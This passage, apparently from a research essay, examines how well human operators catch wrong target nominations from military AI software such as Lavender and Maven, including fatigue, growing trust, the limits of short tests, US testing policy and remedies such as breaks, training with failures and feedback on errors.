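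Some checks may instead have been brief because commanders were willing to accept the errors. An officer who had used Lavender said there was no "zero-error" policy and that the army treated mistakes statistically. Another said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, even if skipping the check risked killing civilians by mistake. This resembles choosing a response criterion that gives little weight to wrong approvals. Under such a policy, an operator who was not tired, rushed or especially trusting might notice that a nomination was doubtful and still approve it.

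The table shows how far the public evidence answers the questions that matter for catch rates, with the kind of source in brackets.

| | Lavender | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| How long did operators work? | About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting unit around the clock; no shift lengths (testimony) | Not public |
| How did their checking change? | Became briefer early in the war (testimony); the military says independent review is mandatory (official record) | Not public |
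| Did they learn of errors? | Rarely for junior militants (testimony) | Officials learned about Minab within days (press report); unknown for the operators |
| Did anyone measure the catch rate? | No published figure; one sample of the machine's accuracy (testimony) | No published figure |

The number of strikes per day doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because nobody outside the military knows how many people were reviewing Maven's nominations at once or how many reviewed each one. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, but this is an outside expert's judgment, not a measurement. Even if reviews were short, the public evidence on Maven could not show whether that was due to orders and tempo or to fatigue or trust in the system.

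If the military kept detailed logs, the pace of the Iran campaign could help investigators separate the effects of haste, growing trust and fatigue. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and about 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. After the first day, the average was roughly 400 a day, less than half the opening pace. If staffing stayed the same, operators then had more time for each target. Their checking should have become more thorough over the month if haste was the main problem, but less thorough if growing trust was. Fatigue would appear as a difference in checking between the first and last hours of a shift that disappeared after sleep.

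## When a short test misstates the catch rate

Suppose an army tries out new targeting software for an afternoon, and 30 newly trained operators catch 90 percent of its wrong nominations. That figure describes operators in the first hours of a shift and on their first day with the software. In a war, most nominations would reach operators who had used it for weeks and were often several hours into a shift. The test result will match the catch rate in the field only if neither difference affects checking, or if their effects cancel out.

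### Averaging over a deployment

Let *C*(*t*, *n*) be the catch rate of operators who have worked for *t* hours since their last break and have already handled *n* of the software's nominations. The field catch rate is the average

*C*(field) = Σ *w*(*t*, *n*) × *C*(*t*, *n*)

where the weight *w*(*t*, *n*) is the share of all wrong nominations that reach operators in that state. A short test with new operators measures *C* only where *t* and *n* are both small.

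The table uses an invented example. An eight-hour shift consists of two four-hour stretches, and operators count as fresh for the first two hours of each. The deployment lasts ten weeks, and operators count as new to the software for the first two weeks. Wrong nominations arrive at a steady rate of ten per shift.

| Operator's state | Share of wrong nominations | Catch rate | Wrong approvals per shift |
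|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, new | 10% | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Fresh, experienced | 40% | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Tired, new | 10% | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Tired, experienced | 40% | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The short test predicted one wrong approval per shift, but the average over the deployment is two and a half.

Experience accounts for more of the 15-point gap than fatigue does. Experience lowers the catch rate by 10 points on 80 percent of the wrong nominations, which takes 8 points off the average. Fatigue also lowers it by 10 points, but on half of the wrong nominations, which takes off 5. The remaining 2 points come from operators who are both tired and experienced, whose catch rate is 5 points lower than the two separate losses add up to.

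In this example, extending the test to a full four-hour stretch with new operators would give a catch rate of 85 percent. A short test with experienced operators would give 80 percent, which is closer to the true figure. The four-hour test with new operators would be the closer one in a unit that replaced its staff every few weeks but kept them at the screen for long stretches.

Working hours can reliably set the weights only if wrong nominations arrive evenly. If 70 percent of them came in the second half of each stretch, perhaps because the queue grew then, the field rate would fall to 72 percent. Duty rosters and software logs could show how long each operator had been working and how many nominations they had handled.

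The number *n* is also a simplified measure of experience. Two operators who have each handled 5,000 nominations may check very differently if one has been told of 30 errors and the other of none. A realistic test would therefore give operators the same feedback they would get in the field, even if that is none.

### Why people may check better in a trial

A trial can also overstate how well operators will do when they are rested and new to the aid. Participants usually know that the trial is partly a test of whether they catch mistakes, so they expect some. As the earlier signal detection example showed, it makes sense to require more evidence before rejecting a nomination when errors are rarer. An operator who has learned to expect few errors could therefore catch a much smaller share of them than an equally alert and able participant who expects many. Planting extra errors to get results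 faster would encourage participants to expect many.

Participants also know that somebody will study their decisions. A targeting cell's software may record decisions too, but operators have less reason to expect anyone to review a routine approval. Being watched probably makes most people more careful, though an officer whose commander wants the system to pass might approve nominations faster. The laboratory experiments cannot measure this effect, because all their participants knew they were in an experiment.

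Participants in a one-hour trial also know from the start that it will be short, so unlike someone beginning an eight-hour shift, they have no reason to save effort. Reichenbach and colleagues avoided this problem by leading all their student participants to expect a longer session than they got.

A military test could use the same method to measure how the expected length of work affects the catch rate. One group would expect to work for an hour and another for a full shift, and both would see the same wrong nomination after 40 minutes. If the first group caught it more often, part of a good short-test result would come from operators knowing that the work was nearly over.

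A longer test would not remove all of these influences. Participants may get used to being watched after a few days, and a long run of correct nominations should make them expect fewer errors. But people who know they are in a six-week test may still check more carefully than they would in the sixth week of a war.

### When a short test is too pessimistic

Short tests can also make operators look worse than they will be in the field. New users may still be learning to read the display, and some participants may not try very hard because a mistaken approval in a simulation kills nobody.

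In a second invented example, the software's images are hard to interpret at first. Rested operators catch 70 percent of errors when they are new to the software and 85 percent once they have experience with it. Fatigue lowers both figures by 10 points. With the same weights as before, the field catch rate is 77 percent. The short test would predict three wrong approvals per shift, but the average would be 2.3.

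The first system has a catch rate of 90 percent in the short test and 75 percent in the field, while the second has 70 percent in the test and 77 percent in the field. An army that chose between them by short test would pick the first. If both systems made the same number of errors, that choice would lead to slightly more wrong approvals.

Several published results suggest that later performance can be better:

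- **Practice.** Hurault and colleagues' aircrew made fewer errors the day after a training session with feedback. The hit rate of baggage screeners who worked longer sessions also rose over four months.
- **Learned distrust.** In the two-hour tank simulation, participants followed the software less as the session went on, perhaps because they had seen many of its mistakes.
- **Extra effort.** The German students in the sleep-loss experiment caught the aid's first error more often after a night awake than by day.

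None of these results comes from people who had used a very reliable aid for weeks. The aircrew received feedback and encountered frequent errors, the screeners had no machine recommendation to accept, and the students used their reliable aid for only two sessions.

The studies by Bailey and Scerbo come closer to long use of accurate software, and in them monitoring got worse with experience. A short test is therefore more likely to understate the field catch rate when the software makes frequent errors and operators learn about them, and more likely to overstate the rate when errors are rare and operators seldom hear of them. This is an inference from separate experiments, since no single study has compared the two situations over weeks.

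### How many operators a longer test needs

With very reliable software, a test might measure whether operators catch its first failure. Each operator can provide only one such result, so testers would need separate groups for early and late failures. They couldn't use a second failure in place of a first, because in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the second failure lowered trust less than the first did.

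If the true catch rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p̄* is their average, the usual estimate of the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the group size, not the number of nominations handled. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, at 80 percent.

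For a fall from 90 to 70 percent, the formula gives 62 operators per group (61.6 rounded up), or 124 in total. An exact test, which is more cautious with small numbers, would need about 72 per group. Smaller falls require many more people.

| Fall in catch rate | Operators per group |
|---|---|
| 90% to 65% | 43 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 75% | 100 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |

With 22 people per group, as in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, a comparison between two groups would detect a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 70 percent only a little more than one time in three.

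Showing each operator several errors would not solve the problem. Those who caught the first error would be on their guard afterwards. Those who missed it and never found out might still trust the software fully, but they would not be a typical group, because it would exclude the most careful operators. The later results would therefore mix people who had become more suspicious with people who had checked poorly from the beginning.

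Testing is much easier when the software errs often. In the first invented example, operators met ten wrong nominations per shift, so most would see their first failure within an hour or two, and a test could count every error after that. On average, the first hours of the two four-hour stretches would together contain 2.5 errors, as would the last hours. One day's work by 25 operators would therefore provide about 62 errors from the first hours and about 62 from the last. The number actually required could differ somewhat, because decisions by the same person are not independent.

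A short test could show whether people catch fewer errors late in a stretch, but not what happens after weeks of use. An army would learn little from it about software that errs only once every few shifts.

### Varying hours and experience separately

To separate fatigue from experience, a test needs four groups, one for each combination of fresh or tired and new or experienced. But at 40 nominations an hour, a new operator has seen 140 after three and a half hours and only 20 after half an hour, so the tired new operators also have more experience than the fresh ones. To match them, the fresh new operators could review another 120 nominations the day before, in short sessions with breaks.

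| | Wrong nomination after 30 minutes | Wrong nomination after 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| New to the software | 120 nominations the day before, then 20 in the session | 140 nominations in the session |
| Six weeks of use | About 9,600 nominations over six weeks, then 20 in the session | About 9,600 nominations over six weeks, then 140 in the session |

All four groups should see the wrong nomination at the same time of day, so the fresh operators would start work three hours later. They should also expect to work a full shift. Rotating several wrong nominations among the groups would keep one unusually easy image from skewing the result.

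Comparing veterans with recruits would not isolate the effect of experience with the software, because veterans also have more practice at the job and may have stayed in it because they were good at it. It would be better to choose half of a unit at random to start using the software six weeks early, while the other half checks the same kind of imagery without it, so that both halves gain the same general practice.

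To test how operators respond to the software's first failure, testers would have to use only correct nominations during those six weeks. But six weeks without an error would be unrealistic, because software that is right 99 percent of the time would normally make about 96 errors in 9,600 nominations. To estimate the field catch rate, testers should therefore leave the ordinary errors in.

The test should also record which evidence operators examine. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure opened more of the necessary readings than the others, but the two groups' decision times did not differ significantly. Decision times alone would not have revealed the difference in checking.

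With the catch rates from the first invented example and one result per operator, the test would need about 80 people in each of its four groups, or about 320 in total, to detect the average effect of either fatigue or experience. Hurault and colleagues tested 40 aircrew, and the Navy's sonar experiment had 36 participants. Detecting the extra 5-point loss among people who were both tired and experienced would take about 2,000 per group, which is hardly feasible.

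An army can find out whether 90 percent is too optimistic without knowing exactly how fatigue and experience combine to cause the decline. With 80 people per group, the weighted average would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a result of 75 percent would clearly rule out 90 percent. Putting more of the 320 people in the two experienced groups, which account for most of the weighted average, would reduce the margin to about 5 points.

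### What official guidance requires

The central US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires "realistic" testing but sets no minimum test length, number of operator hours or period of repeated use. Running a full-length shift could count as part of making a test realistic, though in the directive the word mainly refers to the operating environment and an adversary's countermeasures.

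The directive also requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Certification at the end of training would correspond to the top row of the first table, where operators are rested and new to the aid. The services must review the training periodically, but the directive does not require them to measure the same operators again after months of using the aid.

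Some of its monitoring rules come closer. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime can identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. A gradual decline in checking could reasonably count as a change in use. But this rule is part of a special review for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, and systems in which an operator selects each target are exempt. For those systems, the monitoring requirement covers changes to the system's design or operating environment, which don't include a gradual decline in an operator's checking.

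It is also debatable whether the directive covers targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. The rules may already be changing, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

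The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets more detailed requirements for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Test plans must include a strategy for evaluating how people and the machine work together. Testers must also assess whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behaviour by the system, which is close to measuring a catch rate. The manual does not specify how long users should have been working, or how much experience they should have, when testers assess this.

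The manual extends testing into a system's years of service, and its reasons for testing again are new sensors, new data, changes to the AI model and changing threats. Changes in operators' checking are not on the list, but a tester could add them without breaking any rule because some of the listed reasons are only examples. The manual's human-machine measures include "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", with no matching item for too much confidence. On that item alone, an operator who had come to trust the software completely would count as a success.

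Two newer US guidebooks cover developmental testing, which takes place while a system is still being built and refined. The Department of Defense published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. Its companion guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025 and includes a section on Directive 3000.09. Measuring a catch rate after weeks of use fits more naturally into operational testing, where ordinary users work with a nearly finished system.

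The think tank CNAS (2025) has warned that technical measures of how well a system works may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, and it recommends that testers keep revising their metrics. Testers of confirmation software could usefully report the catch rate together with the operators' hours on task and weeks of experience, so that readers know the conditions under which it was measured.

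American allies' standards for human control are similarly broad. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An operator could meet either standard on the first morning of a deployment and fall short of it two months later, and a test held only on the first morning would not reveal the change.

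## What slows or reverses the decline

Some remedies act on fatigue and others on trust, so an army whose operators' catch rate is falling needs to know why before choosing one. Rest may help an operator who has studied images for two hours, but it is unlikely to help one who has learned over two months that the software is nearly always right. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on work other than confirming targets.

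### Breaks and changes of task

European Union rules let airport screeners review X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser and colleagues describe the limit as a precaution without clear evidence. In their hour-long laboratory test, screeners' performance did not decline, with or without breaks.

Breaks can still help. In real airports, detection fell over longer sessions when images came quickly, which is a reason to set session limits by the pace of work as well as by time. Breaks also require more staff. If operators rest for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work, each spends a third of the time away from the screen, and keeping ten seats filled takes 15 people.

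A change of task might restore attention without idle time. Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki compared it with rest in 45 students (*Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, 2025). The students saw a new digit about every second and pressed a key for each one except 3, which came up one time in seven. Like an operator confirming targets, they nearly always gave the same response but occasionally had to withhold it. Halfway through the half-hour task, 15 students rested by watching a three-minute film of landscapes, 17 did a different attention test, and 13 continued without a break.

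Accuracy fell significantly only among the students who had no break. Compared with having no break, changing task had a statistically significant benefit, but resting did not. The estimated benefits of changing task and resting were so close, though, that the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. In all three groups, students' minds wandered more as the session went on.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a model of how people gather evidence before responding. After the rest, students took in the evidence for holding back about as efficiently as before. After the change of task, they took it in less efficiently but waited for more of it before acting. If the same happens in a targeting cell, rest would protect an operator's sensitivity and rotation would make the operator more cautious, but groups of 13 to 17 people are weak support for that conclusion.

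### Meeting failures in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether hearing about an aid's failures is enough or people have to experience them. They trained 23 engineering students on an earlier version of the life-support simulation, warned them all that the aid could fail, and told them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure those students learned of both misses.

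In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed, compared with 18 percent (2 of 11) of those who had experienced such failures in training. The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, which 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second overlooked.

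By then the warned students had experienced a failure themselves. A warning gives people a general reason to check, but that reason seems weaker after each correct recommendation. People who experience a failure learn what an error looks like and the consequences of skipping the check. Training can teach this in a practice session, where the mistake harms nobody.

Experience of missed faults had taught students to watch for faults that raised no alarm, but not to doubt the aid's diagnoses. About 74 percent of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, split almost equally between the two groups, even though the aid had just missed a fault. In an earlier experiment by the same team, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

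An exercise in which targeting software overlooks enemy vehicles would probably teach operators to search the imagery themselves. To teach them to check nominations, the exercise has to include wrong ones. It might even need several kinds of wrong nomination, such as a misidentified truck and a building with an outdated record, but nobody has tested whether seeing one kind of error makes people check for the others.

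Wrong approvals fall after the right kind of failure, as they did after one early wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. This result is hard to reconcile with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though that conclusion may hold for lectures and general practice. Even warnings may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's errors when classifying tissue samples. But those participants worked with the AI on only 60 samples, so the warning's effect had little time to fade.

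It is also uncertain how long the effect of a real failure lasts. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students kept checking more fully for two hours, although their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. At 40 nominations an hour, an operator would see 20 correct ones in half an hour. No experiment in this series followed people for days or weeks afterwards, so an army would have to guess how often to repeat the training.

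### Returning the task to the person

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) temporarily took the automation away. Participants did the three flight tasks from the earlier gauge experiments for three 30-minute sessions, with a computer monitoring the gauges. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring the computer poorly did so. In the control groups, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

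All the groups caught few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more afterwards. The experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it could not show whether the improvement would last through a shift.

The study also does not show why the remedy worked. Taking over may have reminded participants what a faulty gauge looked like, or it may just have broken up the routine. The control groups had no similar interruption. Like the earlier gauge experiments, the study did not measure wrong approvals.

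A targeting cell could hide the software's boxes for ten minutes in every hour and have operators search the imagery without them. Operators would probably find fewer targets, and a commander with a long queue would be tempted to cancel the exercise. Giving it only to operators who need it would save time, but the cell would have to know each person's catch rate. The software could keep running in the background, and another person could settle any disagreements between its labels and the operator's, which would reveal errors on both sides.

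### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy requires the operator to record a judgment before seeing the recommendation. This should stop operators from approving without looking and reduce anchoring, the pull of an answer they have already seen.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of judging an image before seeing the AI's advice, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists agreed 71 percent of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65 percent if they judged first. Among the findings with the clearest right answers, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 percent) and less accurate when it was right (94 against 96 percent). Both differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance. They fit a general reluctance to change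 a recorded answer better than an improved ability to spot the AI's errors.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition its answer appeared with the photographs. In another, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. For this second condition,

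catch rate = (share of AI errors that the first answer contradicts) × (share of those answers that people keep)

The two shares were 74 and 84 percent, which gives a catch rate of 62 percent. The reported figures imply a rate of 72 percent when the advice appeared with the photographs. Judging first did worse because participants who made the same mistake as the AI had no prompt to look again, while those who had already caught the AI's error had a chance to change their minds.

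The second problem also appears in the newest medical test. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's reliability fell from 90 percent in the first ten sounds to 60, 50 and then zero percent in each following set of ten. Every recommendation in the last set was wrong, so accuracy equals the share of AI errors that participants caught. It was 52 percent for participants who judged first and 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With a standard error of about 7 points, that gap could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that judging first helps.

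Participants who judged before seeing the AI's advice were about equally accurate in their first answers throughout, but they became less confident in those answers and gave up some correct ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI because they had read that it was 96 percent accurate. Only 6 of the 48 reported the AI's decline without prompting.

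*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger effect in a simulation of drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 people judged whether a briefly labelled image had shown enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58 percent of their judgments, and accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. Judging from these figures, they abandoned roughly half of the correct judgments that the robot disputed. However, they had to rely on memory because the labels had disappeared, and an operator who can still see the imagery has more reason to keep the original judgment.

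Military training may help people resist bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) surveyed 236 West Point cadets using a similar sequence, in which the cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less than comparable members of the public. Neither this study nor the drone simulation included people who saw the advice first, so neither can show whether the order matters.

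Making people think for themselves before accepting advice has had mixed results in other fields. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in an experiment with trainee teachers. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three techniques for prompting such thought failed to reduce bias in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Time pressure may weaken the remedy further. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates moved about halfway towards the AI's, and they appeared to move further when they had to hurry.

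Judging before seeing the aid's answer may also take longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference, with an average of about 190 seconds per image either way. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 70 physicians, those who judged first took 688 seconds per case and those who used the AI from the start took 631. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, which raised it to 92 seconds, or 15 percent. Judging first did not improve accuracy. If each nomination took 15 percent longer, an operator who handled 40 an hour would handle about 35.

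Target confirmation poses a further difficulty, because the nomination is itself the machine's advice. An operator who sees a box around a truck already knows that the software has classed it as a target. For the operator's judgment to be independent, the display would have to mix nominated vehicles with others that the software had classed as harmless, and show them all without labels. With equal numbers of each, the operator would have twice as many vehicles to judge.

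The recorded judgment might be more useful if the operator who made it could not revise it. Any disagreement with the software could go to a second analyst who did not know which answer came from the machine. This would keep operators from changing correct first judgments, but it would not reveal errors that the operator and the software shared.

### Reporting confirmed errors to operators

Operators' trust in the aid can drift because they seldom hear about the errors they approve. For an operator to hear about one, somebody has to establish what the strike hit, compare it with the nomination, trace the approval to that operator and tell them while they still remember the case. Images taken after the strike may show a ruined building but not who was inside. People may also resist an inquiry that could produce evidence against them.

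An error report would need to include what the operator could have seen at the time. If the operator saw the same outdated record that the software relied on, learning of the error may reduce trust without showing them what to look for next time.

Having a second analyst recheck approvals avoids the wait for an investigation, but it turns up few errors. If 1 percent of nominations are wrong and the operator catches 80 percent of those, about one approval in 500 is wrong. A faultless analyst rechecking 40 approvals an hour would need about 12 hours to find one error, or about four hours if the operator catches only 40 percent. Inserting false nominations, as airports do with pictures of weapons, would supply errors faster.

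Evidence from other fields suggests telling operators about errors in particular, rather than about every outcome. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people learned after each decision whether they had been right. They relied on the AI more as they repeatedly saw it proved right. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, received feedback on the faults they had missed, and most caught the aid's next miss. Because the feedback came together with the experience of failure, the experiment does not show how much the feedback contributed.

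Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and suppliers are better placed than a busy physician to notice when an AI is getting worse. A targeting unit could likewise track the software's error rate centrally and warn operators when it rises, for instance over a new type of terrain. Operators then wouldn't have to notice the change from the few errors they catch themselves.

### Monitoring eyes and bodies

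Sensors could, in principle, show when an operator's attention is slipping. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) built predictive models for tasks that included reading electrocardiograms and taking over from a self-driving car. The best predictions combined sensor data with facts about the person and the setting, such as recent sleep or driving experience. In the healthcare studies, heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and eye movements all helped.

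These models predicted how quickly people responded, not whether they would catch a machine's error. There seems to be no published figure for how well eye or brain measurements predict missed machine errors. Sleepiness is a doubtful substitute because, in the German sleep-loss experiment, a sleepiness alarm would have singled out the group that was better at catching the aid's error.

Eye tracking can show that an operator never looked at the evidence, but not whether an operator who looked at it understood it. Judged by eye tracking alone, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues might have seemed careful.

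Eye tracking may be more useful for improving displays. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) used it to study how people check chest X-rays when an AI's advice is wrong a quarter of the time. A targeting cell could use the same method to find which screen layout gets operators to look at the relevant part of the image.

### Which remedies have a test on targets

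The table leaves out sensors, for lack of any test against missed machine errors.

| Remedy | Closest test to target confirmation | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and changes of task | Baggage screening | 18 weeks |
| Failures in training | Fault diagnosis in a life-support simulation | 2 hours |
| Returning the task to the person | Gauge monitoring in a flight simulation | About 40 minutes |
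| Judging first | Simulated drone strikes | One session |
| Feedback on errors | Aircrew judging descriptions of targets | One day |

Only two remedies, feedback and having operators judge a target before seeing the machine's advice, have been tested on anything like a nominated target, and both tests leave large gaps. The drone-strike simulation, which tested judging first, had no group that saw the advice first. Hurault and colleagues' aircrew improved after practice with feedback, but they had not had a long run of correct advice that could make them complacent. Letting observers destroy the threats they detected also helped in an earlier drone simulation, though they were not checking a machine's choices. The evidence for breaks, training in which the aid fails, and returning the task to the operator comes entirely from other kinds of work. No remedy has been tested with operators who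 had used highly reliable targeting software for weeks.
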